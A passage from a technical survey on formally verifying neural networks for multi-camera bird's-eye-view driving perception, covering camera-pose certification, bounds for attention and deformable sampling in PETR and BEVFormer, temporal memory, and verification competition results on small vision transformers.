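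### When the calibration can vary

Two things can go wrong with a camera's pose (its position and orientation). The calibration may be inaccurate, so that the images stay the same but the features land in slightly wrong places. Or the camera may physically move, which changes the pixels. If the network keeps using the old calibration after the camera moves, its view transformation remains the same linear map and only the input set changes. If the calibration is updated to match the new pose, the map changes too.

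Philion and Fidler tested the first kind of error by adding noise to the camera poses. A network trained on accurate poses did best at low noise, but one trained on very noisy poses did better at high noise. The tests sampled errors, so they do not cover every error up to a given size.

A proof has to account for jumps in the output at the borders between grid cells. Suppose a copy contributes 0.6 to a cell and lies just inside its border. An arbitrarily small change in the calibration can push the copy across, lowering the first cell by 0.6 and raising its neighbour by 0.6. No linear function of the pose can closely approximate the output across the border.

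Between two crossings, every copy stays in its cell and the view transformation does not change. A verifier can therefore divide the range of poses into cases and treat each one as an ordinary problem with fixed calibration. The difficulty is the number of cases. Suppose the calibration error shifts all six cameras of BEVDet-Tiny together along one axis of the grid, and the 249,216 copies are spread evenly relative to the cell borders, which are 0.8 metres apart.

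| Largest shift in either direction | Expected border crossings |
|---|---|
| 0.01 mm | 6 |
| 1 mm | 620 |
| 1 cm | 6,200 |

Each crossing adds a case that requires its own proof about the whole network. Each camera's full pose has three coordinates and three angles, and varying them together produces far more combinations.

The verifier could avoid splitting by letting every copy that might cross contribute anything from zero to its full value to each of the two cells. This is sound, but it again allows one feature to count twice or not at all.

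In BEVDepth, the calibration also affects the depth scores, so the cells' contents change even between crossings. Simple-BEV behaves better because an interpolated feature changes continuously as the sampling point moves across an image. The average over cameras jumps only when a box leaves a camera's view and the number of cameras in the average changes. However, the interpolation weights depend on the pose, so if the image can vary too, the verifier has to bound products of uncertain weights and uncertain features.

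### What has been certified for camera motion

Published certificates cover physical camera motion, which changes the pixels, and only for networks that classify a single image. One set of results comes from MetaRoom, a benchmark in the field's annual competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Its networks have four or six convolutional layers and sort indoor objects into 20 classes from 32 × 56 pixel colour images. The camera either moves along or turns around a single axis.

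The benchmark computes the images by projecting a very dense 3D point cloud of the room into the camera at each pose. It records the lowest and highest value each pixel takes over the range of motion, and these limits form the input set. A single number, the camera's displacement, determines all 5,376 pixel values, but the resulting box lets each value vary independently.

The motions are tiny, typically limited to 0.01 millimetres of translation and 0.00025 degrees of rotation. A rotation of that size shifts a point 45 metres away by 0.2 millimetres. The best tools decided nearly all of the 100 instances. PyRAT reported 97 proofs and 3 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN reported 94 and 5. Since 97 and 5 add up to more than 100, at least two instances received opposite verdicts. Rounding may be the reason, as Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples in the competition violated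 the property on one machine but not on another.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, certify much larger motions and don't need a point cloud. Their team includes Kouvaros and Lomuscio, who in 2018 had proposed verifying over the settings of a transformation. The new method assumes that the visible scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway. Two views of a plane from different poses are related by a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that maps pixel positions in one view to positions in the other:

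H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹

Here K contains the focal length and image centre, R and t are the camera's rotation and translation, n is the direction perpendicular to the plane, and d is the plane's distance. The method also assumes that the camera has no lens distortion and that nothing in the scene blocks the view of anything else as the camera moves. If the camera only rotates about its own centre, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the plane, so the result holds for scenes of any shape.

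The method bounds each pixel as a function of the motion:

1. For a given motion, it uses the inverse of H to find where in the original image the pixel's content comes from, and interpolates the brightness there.
2. It samples this brightness at several motions and fits lower and upper bounds made of straight pieces.
3. The fitted bounds may fail between the samples. The method computes a limit on how fast the brightness can change, called a Lipschitz constant, and uses it to find how far the bounds could be wrong.
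4. It shifts the bounds by that amount, which makes them sound, and passes them to a verifier.

Pixels with these bounds still depend on the same motion, so the verifier keeps the relation between them that MetaRoom's box discards. The bounds would be unsound if the Lipschitz constant were too small. The paper's April 2026 list of corrections notes that earlier code had left out one of the constant's terms.

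The mapping itself has a discontinuity, because computing a pixel position means dividing by a quantity that can reach zero. For sideways rotations, Durand and colleagues found that this happens only between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside the range they verify. Border crossings on a BEV grid, however, occur at tiny motions, and no Lipschitz constant exists there. The method therefore can't handle a varying calibration in Lift-Splat-Shoot without first splitting the calibration range.

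On a small network for handwritten digits, the method certified 76 per cent of images for sideways rotations of up to 1 degree, 25 per cent for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10 degrees. Durand and colleagues then tried a more practical task, a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. They reduced the images to 32 × 32 pixels to make verification feasible and tested only images that the network classified correctly. They certified 16 per cent of these for translations of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree.

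These low rates probably reflect real weaknesses to a large extent, because the network had no robustness training and the verifier is complete for the input set it receives. But that set also contains images that no camera motion would produce, so a failed proof doesn't show that a real motion would change the answer. The method also has to fill in artificial values for the pixels that enter at the edge of the picture. On small colour photographs, repeating the edge pixels instead of filling with black raised the certified rate from 34 to 42 per cent for rotations of up to 2.5 degrees.

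Neither approach has been applied to several cameras. MetaRoom's approach would require a dense point cloud of the whole street, including anything that moves. The homography method would need one set of pixel bounds per camera, all depending on the same motion of the car. On a laptop, this method took about 99 seconds to bound one 32 × 32 colour image for flat rotations of up to 5 degrees. At that rate per pixel, bounding six 256 × 704 images would take about 29 hours before the verifier could start.

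The assumption of a flat scene is the bigger obstacle. When the car's body tilts, its cameras move as well as turn, so the formula still depends on the plane. A street with pedestrians and parked vans is not a plane, and nearby objects shift against the background as the camera moves. Inverse perspective mapping has the same limitation.

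## Moving image features to the ground plane with attention

A network that predicts depth moves each image feature to a position on the ground. Attention works in the opposite direction. Each query stands for an object or a grid cell and collects features from the images. In the detector PETR, every query reads all six images, using the same operations as an ordinary transformer. In BEVFormer, a query reads only a few positions, which the network computes. A verifier then has to bound a feature even though the exact position it is read from is uncertain.

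### Queries that read every image

PETR, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *PETR*, detects 3D objects without building a BEV grid:

1. A backbone turns each image into features at one-sixteenth of its resolution. Six images of 256 × 704 pixels give 4,224 tokens. The smallest images in PETR's own tests, 384 × 1056, give 9,504.
2. For each token, the network takes 64 points at increasing depths along the camera ray, computes their 3D coordinates from the calibration, and turns these into a vector called a position embedding.
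3. Adding this embedding to the token's feature gives the input for the key. The value uses the feature alone, according to the pseudo-code in *FQ-PETR* (2025), a paper on running PETR with low-precision numbers.
4. The network computes 1,500 object queries from trained anchor points in 3D space. In each decoder layer, the queries attend to each other and then to all the image tokens.
5. Each query produces class scores and a box.

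The 3D position embedding is essential for accuracy. PETR reached 30.5 per cent mAP with it, but only 6.9 per cent with an ordinary 2D embedding. The 3D embedding is constant when the calibration is fixed, so it adds no work for the verifier.

For a query q and a token with feature fⱼ and position embedding pⱼ, the attention score is

sⱼ = q · K(fⱼ + pⱼ) / √d

In the first decoder layer, q is constant too, because it comes from trained anchor points and the queries have so far attended only to each other. The score is therefore a linear function of the image feature, so the query-key product adds no relaxation error. The first layer's error comes from softmax and from multiplying the attention weights by the values.

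Changing the pixels can change every feature, so every attention weight depends on 4,224 uncertain scores. Suppose a query is for a truck that covers 40 tokens, and the scores of those tokens are 6 higher than those of the other 4,184. The table gives the truck's share of the attention when each score can vary independently.

| Change allowed in each score | Truck's share of the attention |
|---|---|
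| 0 | 79% |
| ±0.5 | 59% to 91% |
| ±1 | 34% to 97% |
| ±2 | 7% to 99.5% |

At ±1, each background token receives at most about 0.02 per cent of the attention in the truck's worst case, but together they receive 66 per cent. A verifier therefore cannot ignore tokens just because their weights are tiny.

The score box allows all these scores to vary independently, and in the first layer, scores from different cameras actually can. The backbone processes each image separately, so these scores depend on different pixels. A perturbation can therefore raise the scores in five images while lowering those in the sixth.

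From the second layer on, the queries contain information from all six images and are uncertain as well. Each of these layers has 6.3 million query-key scores per attention head, and each score is a sum of products of uncertain quantities. Self-attention among the queries adds another 2.25 million scores.

PETR has one advantage over a stack of ordinary transformer blocks, because every decoder layer computes its image keys from the same backbone features. The intervals of those keys therefore don't widen from layer to layer, so when the query intervals double in width, the error in the query-key products doubles instead of quadrupling.

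A verifier could also subtract the same fixed vector from all the keys. This shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. For example, suppose a one-dimensional query varies between −1 and 1, and the two keys are 10 and 11. Bounding each score separately gives the intervals [−10, 10] and [−11, 11], although the scores never differ by more than 1. Subtracting 10.5 from both keys shrinks each interval to [−0.5, 0.5].

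### Grid cells that choose where to look

BEVFormer has one query for every cell of a 200 × 200 grid, with cells 0.512 metres wide. Letting 40,000 queries attend to all the image tokens would be too expensive, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFormer*, used deformable attention, which reads the feature map at only a few positions. A grid cell gathers features as follows:

1. The network places four reference points above the cell's centre, at heights between −5 and 3 metres.
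2. It projects them into the cameras using the calibration. Usually only one or two cameras see the cell.
3. From the cell's query, it predicts several offsets and attention weights. Each attention head has four sampling points around each reference point.
4. It reads the image features at the shifted positions and averages them using the attention weights.
5. It adds the results for the four heights and averages over the cameras that see the cell.

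If each cell is visible to exactly one camera, each layer takes 640,000 samples per attention head. BEVFormer has six such layers, and each attends to the previous frame's grid before attending to the images.

For a query q, a reference point p and a feature map x, one head computes

Σⱼ Aⱼ W x(p + Δpⱼ),  with Σⱼ Aⱼ = 1

where W is a trained matrix and both the weights Aⱼ and the offsets Δpⱼ come from q. There are no keys to multiply by the query, so the product that causes so much trouble in ordinary attention is gone. The softmax over the weights is also much shorter than PETR's. The new difficulty is x(p + Δpⱼ), in which the feature map and the position are both uncertain.

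The first layer does not have this difficulty if the previous frame's grid is fixed. The initial queries are trained constants, so the offsets and weights are constant too, and gathering the image features is a linear operation. In later layers, the queries depend on the images.

With one layer instead of six, BEVFormer's nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position and velocity, fell only from 51.7 to 50.1 per cent. A one-layer BEVFormer with a fixed previous grid would never sample the images at uncertain positions in this part of the network.

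The rest of the network may still read features at predicted positions. BEVFormer's usual ResNet-101 backbone does this through deformable convolutions, and the detection head does it by using deformable attention again, this time on the BEV grid.

### When the sampling position is uncertain

An offset usually points between the positions of the feature map, so the network interpolates. Let F[m, n] be one entry of the feature at column m and row n. The value at position (u, v) is

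x(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ F[m, n] · h(u − m) · h(v − n),  h(z) = max(0, 1 − |z|)

The function h is a tent that is 1 at zero and falls to 0 at a distance of one position. At most four features have a positive weight at any point. In the square between them, with r = u − m and t = v − n, the formula becomes

x = A + Br + Ct + Drt

where

A = F[m, n]
B = F[m+1, n] − F[m, n]
C = F[m, n+1] − F[m, n]
D = F[m, n] − F[m+1, n] − F[m, n+1] + F[m+1, n+1]

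Each square has its own A, B, C and D. The sampled value is continuous across the border between two squares, but its slope can jump. If three neighbouring features are 0, 1 and 0, the value rises with slope 1 up to the middle feature and then falls with slope −1. The function is therefore only piecewise smooth, and each piece still contains the product rt.

If the features are also uncertain, each term is a product of three uncertain quantities: a feature, a horizontal weight and a vertical weight. The attention weight Aⱼ is a fourth uncertain factor.

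In a worked example, a 5 × 5 window of features is centred on the expected sampling position. One feature entry is 1 on a van and 0 on the road. The leftmost column of the window shows the road and the other four show the van. Each entry can vary by ±0.1.

| Uncertainty of the offset, in both directions | Features that can contribute | Bounds on the sampled value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
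| ±1 | 9 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| ±1.5 | 25 | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| ±2 | 25 | −0.1 to 1.1 |

When the offset is uncertain by two positions, the bound has to cover all 25 features in the window. The verifier can then no longer distinguish the van from the road, even though the features themselves are no more uncertain than in the first row.

These intervals are exact for a single entry, because interpolation averages the features in the window and can reach each of them. But the network reads all the entries of a feature vector at the same position. Suppose a second entry is 1 on the road and 0 on the van. Apart from the ±0.1, the two sampled entries always add up to 1. Separate intervals would allow both to be 0 or both to be 1, as if the network could read one entry from the van and the other from the road.

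Offsets can easily become this uncertain. BEVFormer's queries have 256 entries. If an offset is a weighted sum of these entries, the weights have an average size of 0.05, and each entry can vary by ±0.16, then the interval for the offset is ±2 positions. Two positions correspond to 32 pixels on BEVFormer's finest feature map and 128 pixels on its coarsest.

Branching could restrict a sample to one square at a time, which would remove the jumps in slope. But the window in the example contains 16 squares, so two such samples have 256 combinations. A BEVFormer layer has hundreds of thousands of samples, so branching on all of them is infeasible.

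The simplest remedy is to remove the predicted offsets and weights and read only the fixed reference points. Gathering the image features is then linear in every layer, provided the calibration is fixed. Li and colleagues tested this on BEVFormer without memory, and NDS fell from 44.8 to 42.3 per cent. Harley and colleagues also found only a small advantage for deformable attention over fixed sampling in their comparison for vehicle maps.

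A detector can also avoid the problem, because good detection doesn't require sampling at predicted positions. StreamPETR, a version of PETR with memory, reads all the image tokens (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring Object-Centric Temporal Modeling for Efficient Multi-View 3D Object Detection*). It reached 54.0 per cent NDS with a ResNet-50 backbone and 256 × 704 images, compared with BEVFormer's 51.7 per cent with much larger images. StreamPETR trained for 60 epochs and BEVFormer for 24, so the comparison doesn't show that StreamPETR's design is better.

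### The closest existing bounds

Several verifiers, including the homography method of Durand and colleagues, can handle uncertain positions when the image is known. In *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020) let every pixel move by a limited distance and used the formula A + Br + Ct + Drt to compute exact intervals for the new brightness values.

Results from Ruoss and colleagues suggest that certification quickly becomes harder as position uncertainty grows. On a small digit classifier trained for provable robustness, they certified 90 per cent of images when each pixel could move by 0.3 positions horizontally and vertically, 40 per cent at 0.5 and 2 per cent at 0.7. A slower, exact encoding of the network raised the last two figures to 50 and 15 per cent. When the displacements of neighbouring pixels could differ by at most 0.01 positions, the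 exact encoding certified 91 per cent at 0.5. A verifier for deformable attention would similarly benefit from tracking how offsets depend on the same pixels, though neighbouring grid cells need not have similar offsets.

STR-Cert, Shao and colleagues' verifier for text recognition, comes closest to what BEVFormer needs. Two of the designs it verifies begin with a spatial transformer, a module that straightens curved or slanted text. A small convolutional network predicts control points, and a fixed linear formula turns them into a sampling position for each pixel of the straightened image. The module then interpolates the original image at these positions. Perturbing the image therefore changes both the pixel values and the sampling positions.

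STR-Cert bounds this module in three steps:

1. It computes linear bounds on the control points, and from them on the sampling positions.
2. It encloses each tent function h between two lines. If the input z lies between l and u, with −1 ≤ l < 0 < u ≤ 1, the lower line joins the two end points of the curve. The upper line passes through the tip and has the form az + 1, with a between −1 and 1. Wider intervals need other lines.
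3. It multiplies the horizontal weight, the vertical weight and the pixel value using the product planes from 2020, and adds up the results.

The method works on real text-recognition networks, and it proved most of the tested images robust at the smallest perturbation radius. But its bounds become very loose when positions are uncertain by more than a fraction of a pixel. For example, in a 5 × 5 window where every pixel is 1, the sampled value is 1 at every position. With an uncertainty of ±2 in both directions, the linear upper bounds for the five horizontal weights add up to 3.33. The product plane then replaces each product of two weights with the horizontal weight alone, which repeats this sum for all five rows and gives an upper bound of 16.7. At ±0.5, the bound is still 2.75.

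The bounds are loose because they treat the interpolation weights separately, although the weights always add up to 1. The substitution that Shao and colleagues use for softmax would work here too:

x = F₀ + Σₖ wₖ (Fₖ − F₀)

Here F₀ is the feature whose weight the verifier replaces with 1 minus the sum of the other weights, and the sum in the bound runs over the other features in the window. In the example every difference is zero, so the bound is exact. A verifier could also cap the result at the largest feature in the window, which takes almost no computation.

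Reusing the bounds for BEVFormer would require other changes:

- The verifier must also multiply each sample by an uncertain attention weight.
- The text images have 20 × 100 grey pixels, so the module takes 2,000 samples of one number each. BEVFormer takes 640,000 samples per head in each of six layers, and each sample is a vector.
- The text module's positions come from a small network at the very start. BEVFormer's offsets depend on earlier transformer layers, whose bounds are already loose.
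- Anyone reimplementing the method should derive the lines for h again. In two cases in the appendix, the upper and lower lines appear to be swapped. For inputs between −2 and −0.5, for instance, no slope makes the printed upper line valid. The main text correctly refers to the ReLU rule for these cases.

A literature search found no verifier for deformable attention with uncertain sampling positions. The search did not cover the lists of operations that general tools such as α,β-CROWN support, so an unpublished or undocumented implementation may exist.

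### Memory from earlier frames

A single frame contains little information about speed, and a parked lorry can hide a cyclist who was visible a second earlier. BEVFormer therefore keeps the previous frame's grid, and StreamPETR keeps some of its queries from earlier frames. This memory improves both detectors considerably. It raised BEVFormer's NDS from 44.8 to 51.7 per cent and cut its average velocity error from 0.80 to 0.39 metres per second.

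The easiest property to verify allows changes only in the current images and treats the memory as fixed. This is realistic for a brief disturbance but not for dirt on a lens, which affects every frame. If earlier images can change too, the memory becomes another uncertain input.

BEVFormer first shifts the previous grid to account for the car's movement, which is a fixed operation if that movement is known. Each cell then uses deformable attention to sample from both the current queries and the previous grid, at offsets predicted from the two together. Uncertainty in the previous grid therefore affects both the sampled values and the sampling locations in all six layers.

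When Li and colleagues predicted BEVFormer's offsets and weights for this step from the current query alone, NDS fell only from 51.7 to 51.3 per cent. This change would help a verifier. The first layer's queries are constants, so that layer would read the previous grid at fixed positions even if the grid's contents were uncertain.

StreamPETR stores 256 queries from each of the last four frames. It starts each new frame with 644 trained queries and 256 from the previous frame. These 900 queries attend to themselves and to the 1,024 stored ones, a total of 1,924 keys, before they attend to the image tokens.

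The stored queries also go through a modified layer normalization. StreamPETR computes the scale γ and shift β, which are normally constants, from the car's movement, the time since the stored frame and the object's predicted velocity:

output = γ(movement, time, velocity) · LN(x) + β(movement, time, velocity)

The predicted velocity depends on earlier images, so γ is uncertain and the verifier has to bound another product. Computing γ from only the car's movement would avoid this, because γ is constant if that movement is known. When Wang and colleagues tested this version of StreamPETR, it reached 50.1 per cent NDS, compared with 50.5 with all three inputs.

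A verifier can process several frames as one long network. For BEVFormer, four frames mean 24 images and 24 encoder layers. But no fixed number of frames covers everything the memory depends on, because each frame's memory already contains information from the one before. Shortening StreamPETR's queue from four frames to one barely reduces its accuracy (from 50.5 to 50.1 per cent NDS), but the remaining frame's memory still carries information from earlier frames.

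Whether the bounds stay useful depends on how much they widen per frame. In a simple model, each frame multiplies the width of the memory's bounds by a factor a, and the new images add 0.1. With a = 0.5, the width never exceeds 0.2. With a = 1.2, it reaches 2.6 after 10 frames and 734 after 40, the number of annotated frames in a 20-second nuScenes scene. Layer normalization would stop the growth long before that, but at a width that no longer depends on the images. Because a describes the bounds rather than the network, the bounds can grow this way even if the effect of old disturbances on the network fades quickly.

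### Choosing which queries to keep

Out of 900 queries, StreamPETR stores the 256 with the highest classification scores. This top-k selection is discontinuous. If the queries ranked 256th and 257th have almost equal scores, a tiny change in a pixel can swap them, which replaces one stored vector with a completely different one. The order of the stored queries doesn't matter, because attention treats them as a set.

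With an interval for each score, a verifier can settle many cases. A query is certain to stay if at most 255 others could score as high, and certain to drop out if at least 256 others must score higher. The remaining places go to some of the undecided queries. If 250 queries are certain to stay and 20 are undecided, with 6 places left, there are 38,760 possible memories, too many to verify one by one.

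A looser method could cover all of them at once. Leaving a key out of softmax has the same effect as setting its exponential to zero, so the verifier could keep all 20 candidates as keys and lower the bottom of each one's exponential range to zero. The exact softmax step of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi still works with these wider ranges, as long as at least one key is certain to be present. The bound is sound but allows any number of the 20 candidates to be present, from none to all.

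This handles the candidates as keys, but candidates from the latest frame also become queries in the next frame and can produce their own boxes. The property must then hold whether or not each of these boxes exists.

The uncertain candidates probably have little effect on the detector's accuracy, because they have the lowest scores among the stored queries and most street scenes contain far fewer than 256 objects. To use this, a verifier would have to prove that the other queries give them little attention, which again requires tight bounds on softmax.

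Selection at the end of a network is less of an obstacle to verification. BEVFormer produces 900 boxes and keeps the 300 with the highest confidence. This step can remove the box for a clearly visible car only if at least 300 other boxes score higher. If the property concerns only such confident detections, even loose bounds on the scores may be enough to rule this out.

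## What has been verified on whole transformers

The complete transformers that researchers have verified so far are small classifiers, far smaller than PETR or BEVFormer. The standard test in which every pixel of a colour image may change uses networks with at most 76,000 parameters and images of 32 × 32 pixels. On this test, the best verifier with a good record of correctness has found proofs for about 60 per cent of the selected images. That percentage depends on the selection, which leaves out the easiest images and those with known counterexamples.

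### From one word to every pixel

The first results were for text. The 2020 verifier handled sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, DeepT has since run on twelve-layer models, and Liu and colleagues applied BuFFeT to the four-layer TinyBERT. Most of these tests allowed only one word to change, which makes attention much easier to bound than it is for images.

If a sentence has 32 tokens and only the fifth varies, each attention head computes 32 × 32 = 1,024 scores. In the first layer, 961 of them are constants and 62 multiply an uncertain vector by a constant one, which is linear. Only the fifth token's score with itself multiplies two uncertain vectors. If the input is an image with 32 patches and every pixel may change, all 1,024 scores multiply two uncertain vectors.

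The text results are also mostly average radii over a few sentences. They measure how far a typical word can move, but not the share of inputs a verifier can prove robust at a fixed ε.

STR-Cert let every pixel of a grey text image change and proved most of its test images at the smallest radius.

### Branching on four small vision transformers

Shi and colleagues used GenBaB, their branch-and-bound method for general nonlinear functions, to verify four vision transformers that classify colour photographs. The models had one or two layers and three or six attention heads. The researchers trained them on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, which uses attacked images, at ε = 1/255, the same radius as in verification. They consider formal verification impossible without such training unless ε is much smaller.

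They removed every image that plain CROWN could already verify and every image for which a gradient-based attack found a counterexample, then kept at most 100 per network. This left 300 cases, each with a limit of 300 seconds on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. The table shows how many were verified.

| Network | Cases | DeepT | α,β-CROWN without branching | Branching on ReLUs only | Branching on all operations |
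|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| Total | 300 | 2 | 22 | 235 | 242 |

Branching raised the total from 22 to 242, or 81 per cent of the cases. This certified rate applies only to the selected images, not to CIFAR-10 as a whole. Adding the easy images back would raise it, and adding the attackable and misclassified ones would lower it. The selection also puts DeepT at a disadvantage.

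GenBaB branches only if linear relaxation with optimized slopes fails. For each input to a nonlinear operation, it then estimates how much splitting that input's interval in two would improve the bound. It splits the interval with the largest estimated improvement, at a point taken from a precomputed table, and adds the split as a constraint when bounding the two resulting cases.

Computing the true bound for every possible cut would take far too long, so GenBaB needs a fast estimate. During the initial run, it stores two linear functions of the image that bound each candidate value from below and above. To score a cut, it recomputes only the relaxations directly after the value being cut, then substitutes the stored functions instead of going back through the layers between that value and the input.

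The scoring rule accounts for most of the improvement on some networks. On a small network with sine activations, the verifier proved 9 of 100 cases with a simpler rule adapted from ReLU verification, 56 with the new rule, and 60 with the new rule and the precomputed cutting points. The table of cutting points takes about 12 minutes to prepare for a vision transformer, and the verifier can reuse it for every image.

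### Why cutting ReLUs is almost enough

Branching on ReLUs alone, with no cuts outside the feed-forward layers, was enough for 213 of the 220 proofs that branching added. This is surprising if attention is the hardest part of a transformer to bound. Two rules for choosing the ReLUs gave the same counts.

GenBaB updates only the interval it cuts. In the ReLU-only runs, the intervals that feed the attention products and softmax therefore stayed as wide as at the start. The cuts still helped indirectly, since each one restricts the images that a subproblem has to cover. Relaxations of attention based on the initial intervals were good enough in 235 of 300 cases.

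The small radius probably explains much of this. The error in a product of two uncertain quantities shrinks with the square of the interval width, while the error in an undecided ReLU shrinks only in proportion to the width. With narrow intervals, as in one or two layers at ε = 1/255, the ReLUs therefore cause most of the error, which makes this a favourable setting for attention. With wide intervals, from a larger ε or many earlier layers, the products cause more error than the ReLUs.

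Cutting the other operations as well proved only 7 of the 65 cases that ReLU cuts had left open. Attention may still cause much of the error in the other 58, because cuts are much less effective on attention than on ReLUs. One cut makes a ReLU exactly linear, but cutting a query entry's interval in half only halves the largest error in its product with a key entry. A score in a head of length 16 adds up 16 such products, so halving the error in all of them takes 16 cuts, which create 65,536 subproblems.

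Some of the 58 may also have counterexamples that the attack missed.

A second experiment suggests that the balance changes at larger radii. Shi and colleagues ran GenBaB on three MNIST attention networks from Wei and colleagues, using 500 images per network and ε = 0.02, about five times the radius used for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Wei and colleagues' bounds | α,β-CROWN without branching | GenBaB | Attack found no counterexample |
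|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

GenBaB settled nearly every image on the small and medium networks. On the large one, 250 of the 500 images have neither a proof nor a counterexample. The three networks differ in more than size, so the experiment doesn't show why the large one was harder to verify. Without branching, α,β-CROWN also did worse on the large network than Wei and colleagues' curved bounds on softmax, so the quality of the softmax relaxation mattered. GenBaB works with any linear relaxation and could use better ones, possibly including Vertex-Softmax.

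### The competition benchmark

In 2023, the α,β-CROWN team submitted two similar vision transformers as a benchmark for the field's annual competition. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the 2026 edition kept both and added no larger ones.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
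| Patch size in pixels | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Radius in adversarial training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Interval bounds in training | No | Yes, with a small weight |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 59.8% | 62.2% |

The networks have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. Even the second network, with 16 patches, has only 256 attention scores per head in each layer, whereas a PETR decoder layer has 6.3 million between object queries and image tokens.

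The property is robustness at ε = 1/255. As in the GenBaB experiments, the benchmark leaves out images that a CROWN-like method can prove and images with a known counterexample. The attack used for this was thorough, with 1,000 random starts of 100 steps each. The benchmark has 100 images per network and a limit of 100 seconds per image. These are the 2026 results:

| Tool | Properties reported as proved, out of 200 |
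|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

No tool found a counterexample. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack and then linear relaxation without branching, is not listed among the tools that solved anything. It may have failed to process the networks, but its absence is consistent with the GenBaB experiments, where results without branching were weak.

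ACT's perfect score is hard to believe. On the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses convolutional networks, ACT proved 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. On a synthetic benchmark, it proved only one of the 50 true properties. It also received 10 penalties in the regular track for incorrect or unsupported answers. Seven came from a benchmark with eight false properties, where ACT either declared a false property proved or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

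The competition's rules would not expose a false proof on the transformer benchmark. A tool must supply the offending input when it reports a violation, but it can report a proof without supplying anything. A correct answer earns 10 points and a false proof loses 150, but the penalty applies only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The thorough attack had already removed nearly all images for which a tool might find one. According to the benchmark's description, the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. All 200 properties could be true, but ACT's result is weak evidence that they are.

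This leaves α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs, or 61.5 per cent, as the best credible result. Vibecheck, a verifier written over two months by the AI coding agent Claude Code, produced 111. It finished second overall and received no penalties in the regular track, including on a benchmark with well-hidden counterexamples. However, that benchmark contains only feedforward and convolutional networks, so it does not test how either tool handles attention.

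Convolutional networks in the same competition are much larger. The two CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 cases within the same 100-second limit. It also proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values, although some of them let only a single pixel change. Perturbation sizes differ between benchmarks, so these figures don't measure exactly how much harder attention makes verification, but existing tools can handle far larger networks when there is no attention.

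The competition also has an object detector without attention, a simplified YOLOv2 with a small backbone that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of its 72 properties. Each property requires at least one box to keep detecting the original object with sufficient confidence. The properties don't cover additional false boxes, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

### Large networks with five inputs

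One benchmark includes vision transformers in networks with up to 68 million parameters. Each network generates an image of a vehicle ahead and then estimates the vehicle's distance. It has two parts, trained together as a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). The generator takes the desired distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces an image of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. The discriminator takes this image and outputs a distance estimate and a score for how real the image looks.

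The verifier treats both parts as one network with five inputs. It has to prove that if each input stays within a small range, the estimated distance stays within a slightly larger range around the requested distance.

In 2026, the benchmark had 21 properties and eight networks, some convolutional and some with transformer parts. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 properties, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. PyRAT settled 19 and NeuralSAT 16. Since each of the two leading tools left only one property open, each must have settled all or all but one of the properties of the transformer versions. But the results don't show which network each property belongs to, so all 8 proofs could be for convolutional versions, with only counterexamples found for the transformer versions.

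The small number of inputs makes this possible, because a verifier can divide the input ranges instead of cutting values inside the network. Dividing each of five ranges into four parts gives 1,024 boxes, each a quarter as wide in every direction. If the intervals inside the network shrink in proportion, the errors in the attention products fall to a sixteenth. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, dividing every range into two parts gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits.

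Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. For a BEV network, properties with few free variables, such as a camera's pose or the brightness of a scene, are better candidates for verification than properties that let every pixel vary. The verifier still has to bound the whole network for every box, so each step takes more computation when the network is large.

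The cGAN proofs also cover less of driving than the task suggests, because they apply only to images that the generator can produce from the chosen ranges. If the generator never produces a van with its rear doors open, the proofs don't cover images of one.

Another benchmark, LinearizeNN, concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from generated images, with four inputs and 203,000 parameters. The competition's overview lists a vision transformer among the benchmark's components. However, one of the nine tools that settled all 60 properties, Bright, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, so these networks probably contain no attention and add no evidence about whole transformers.

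### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, so the order of operations can change a result. For example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the 1 is lost in the first sum. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. Graphics cards and processors may add the terms of a large sum in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

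Rounding error affects the verifier as well as the network. If a verifier computes a lower bound of 0.0000001 on the margin, the true bound may be negative and have been rounded up.

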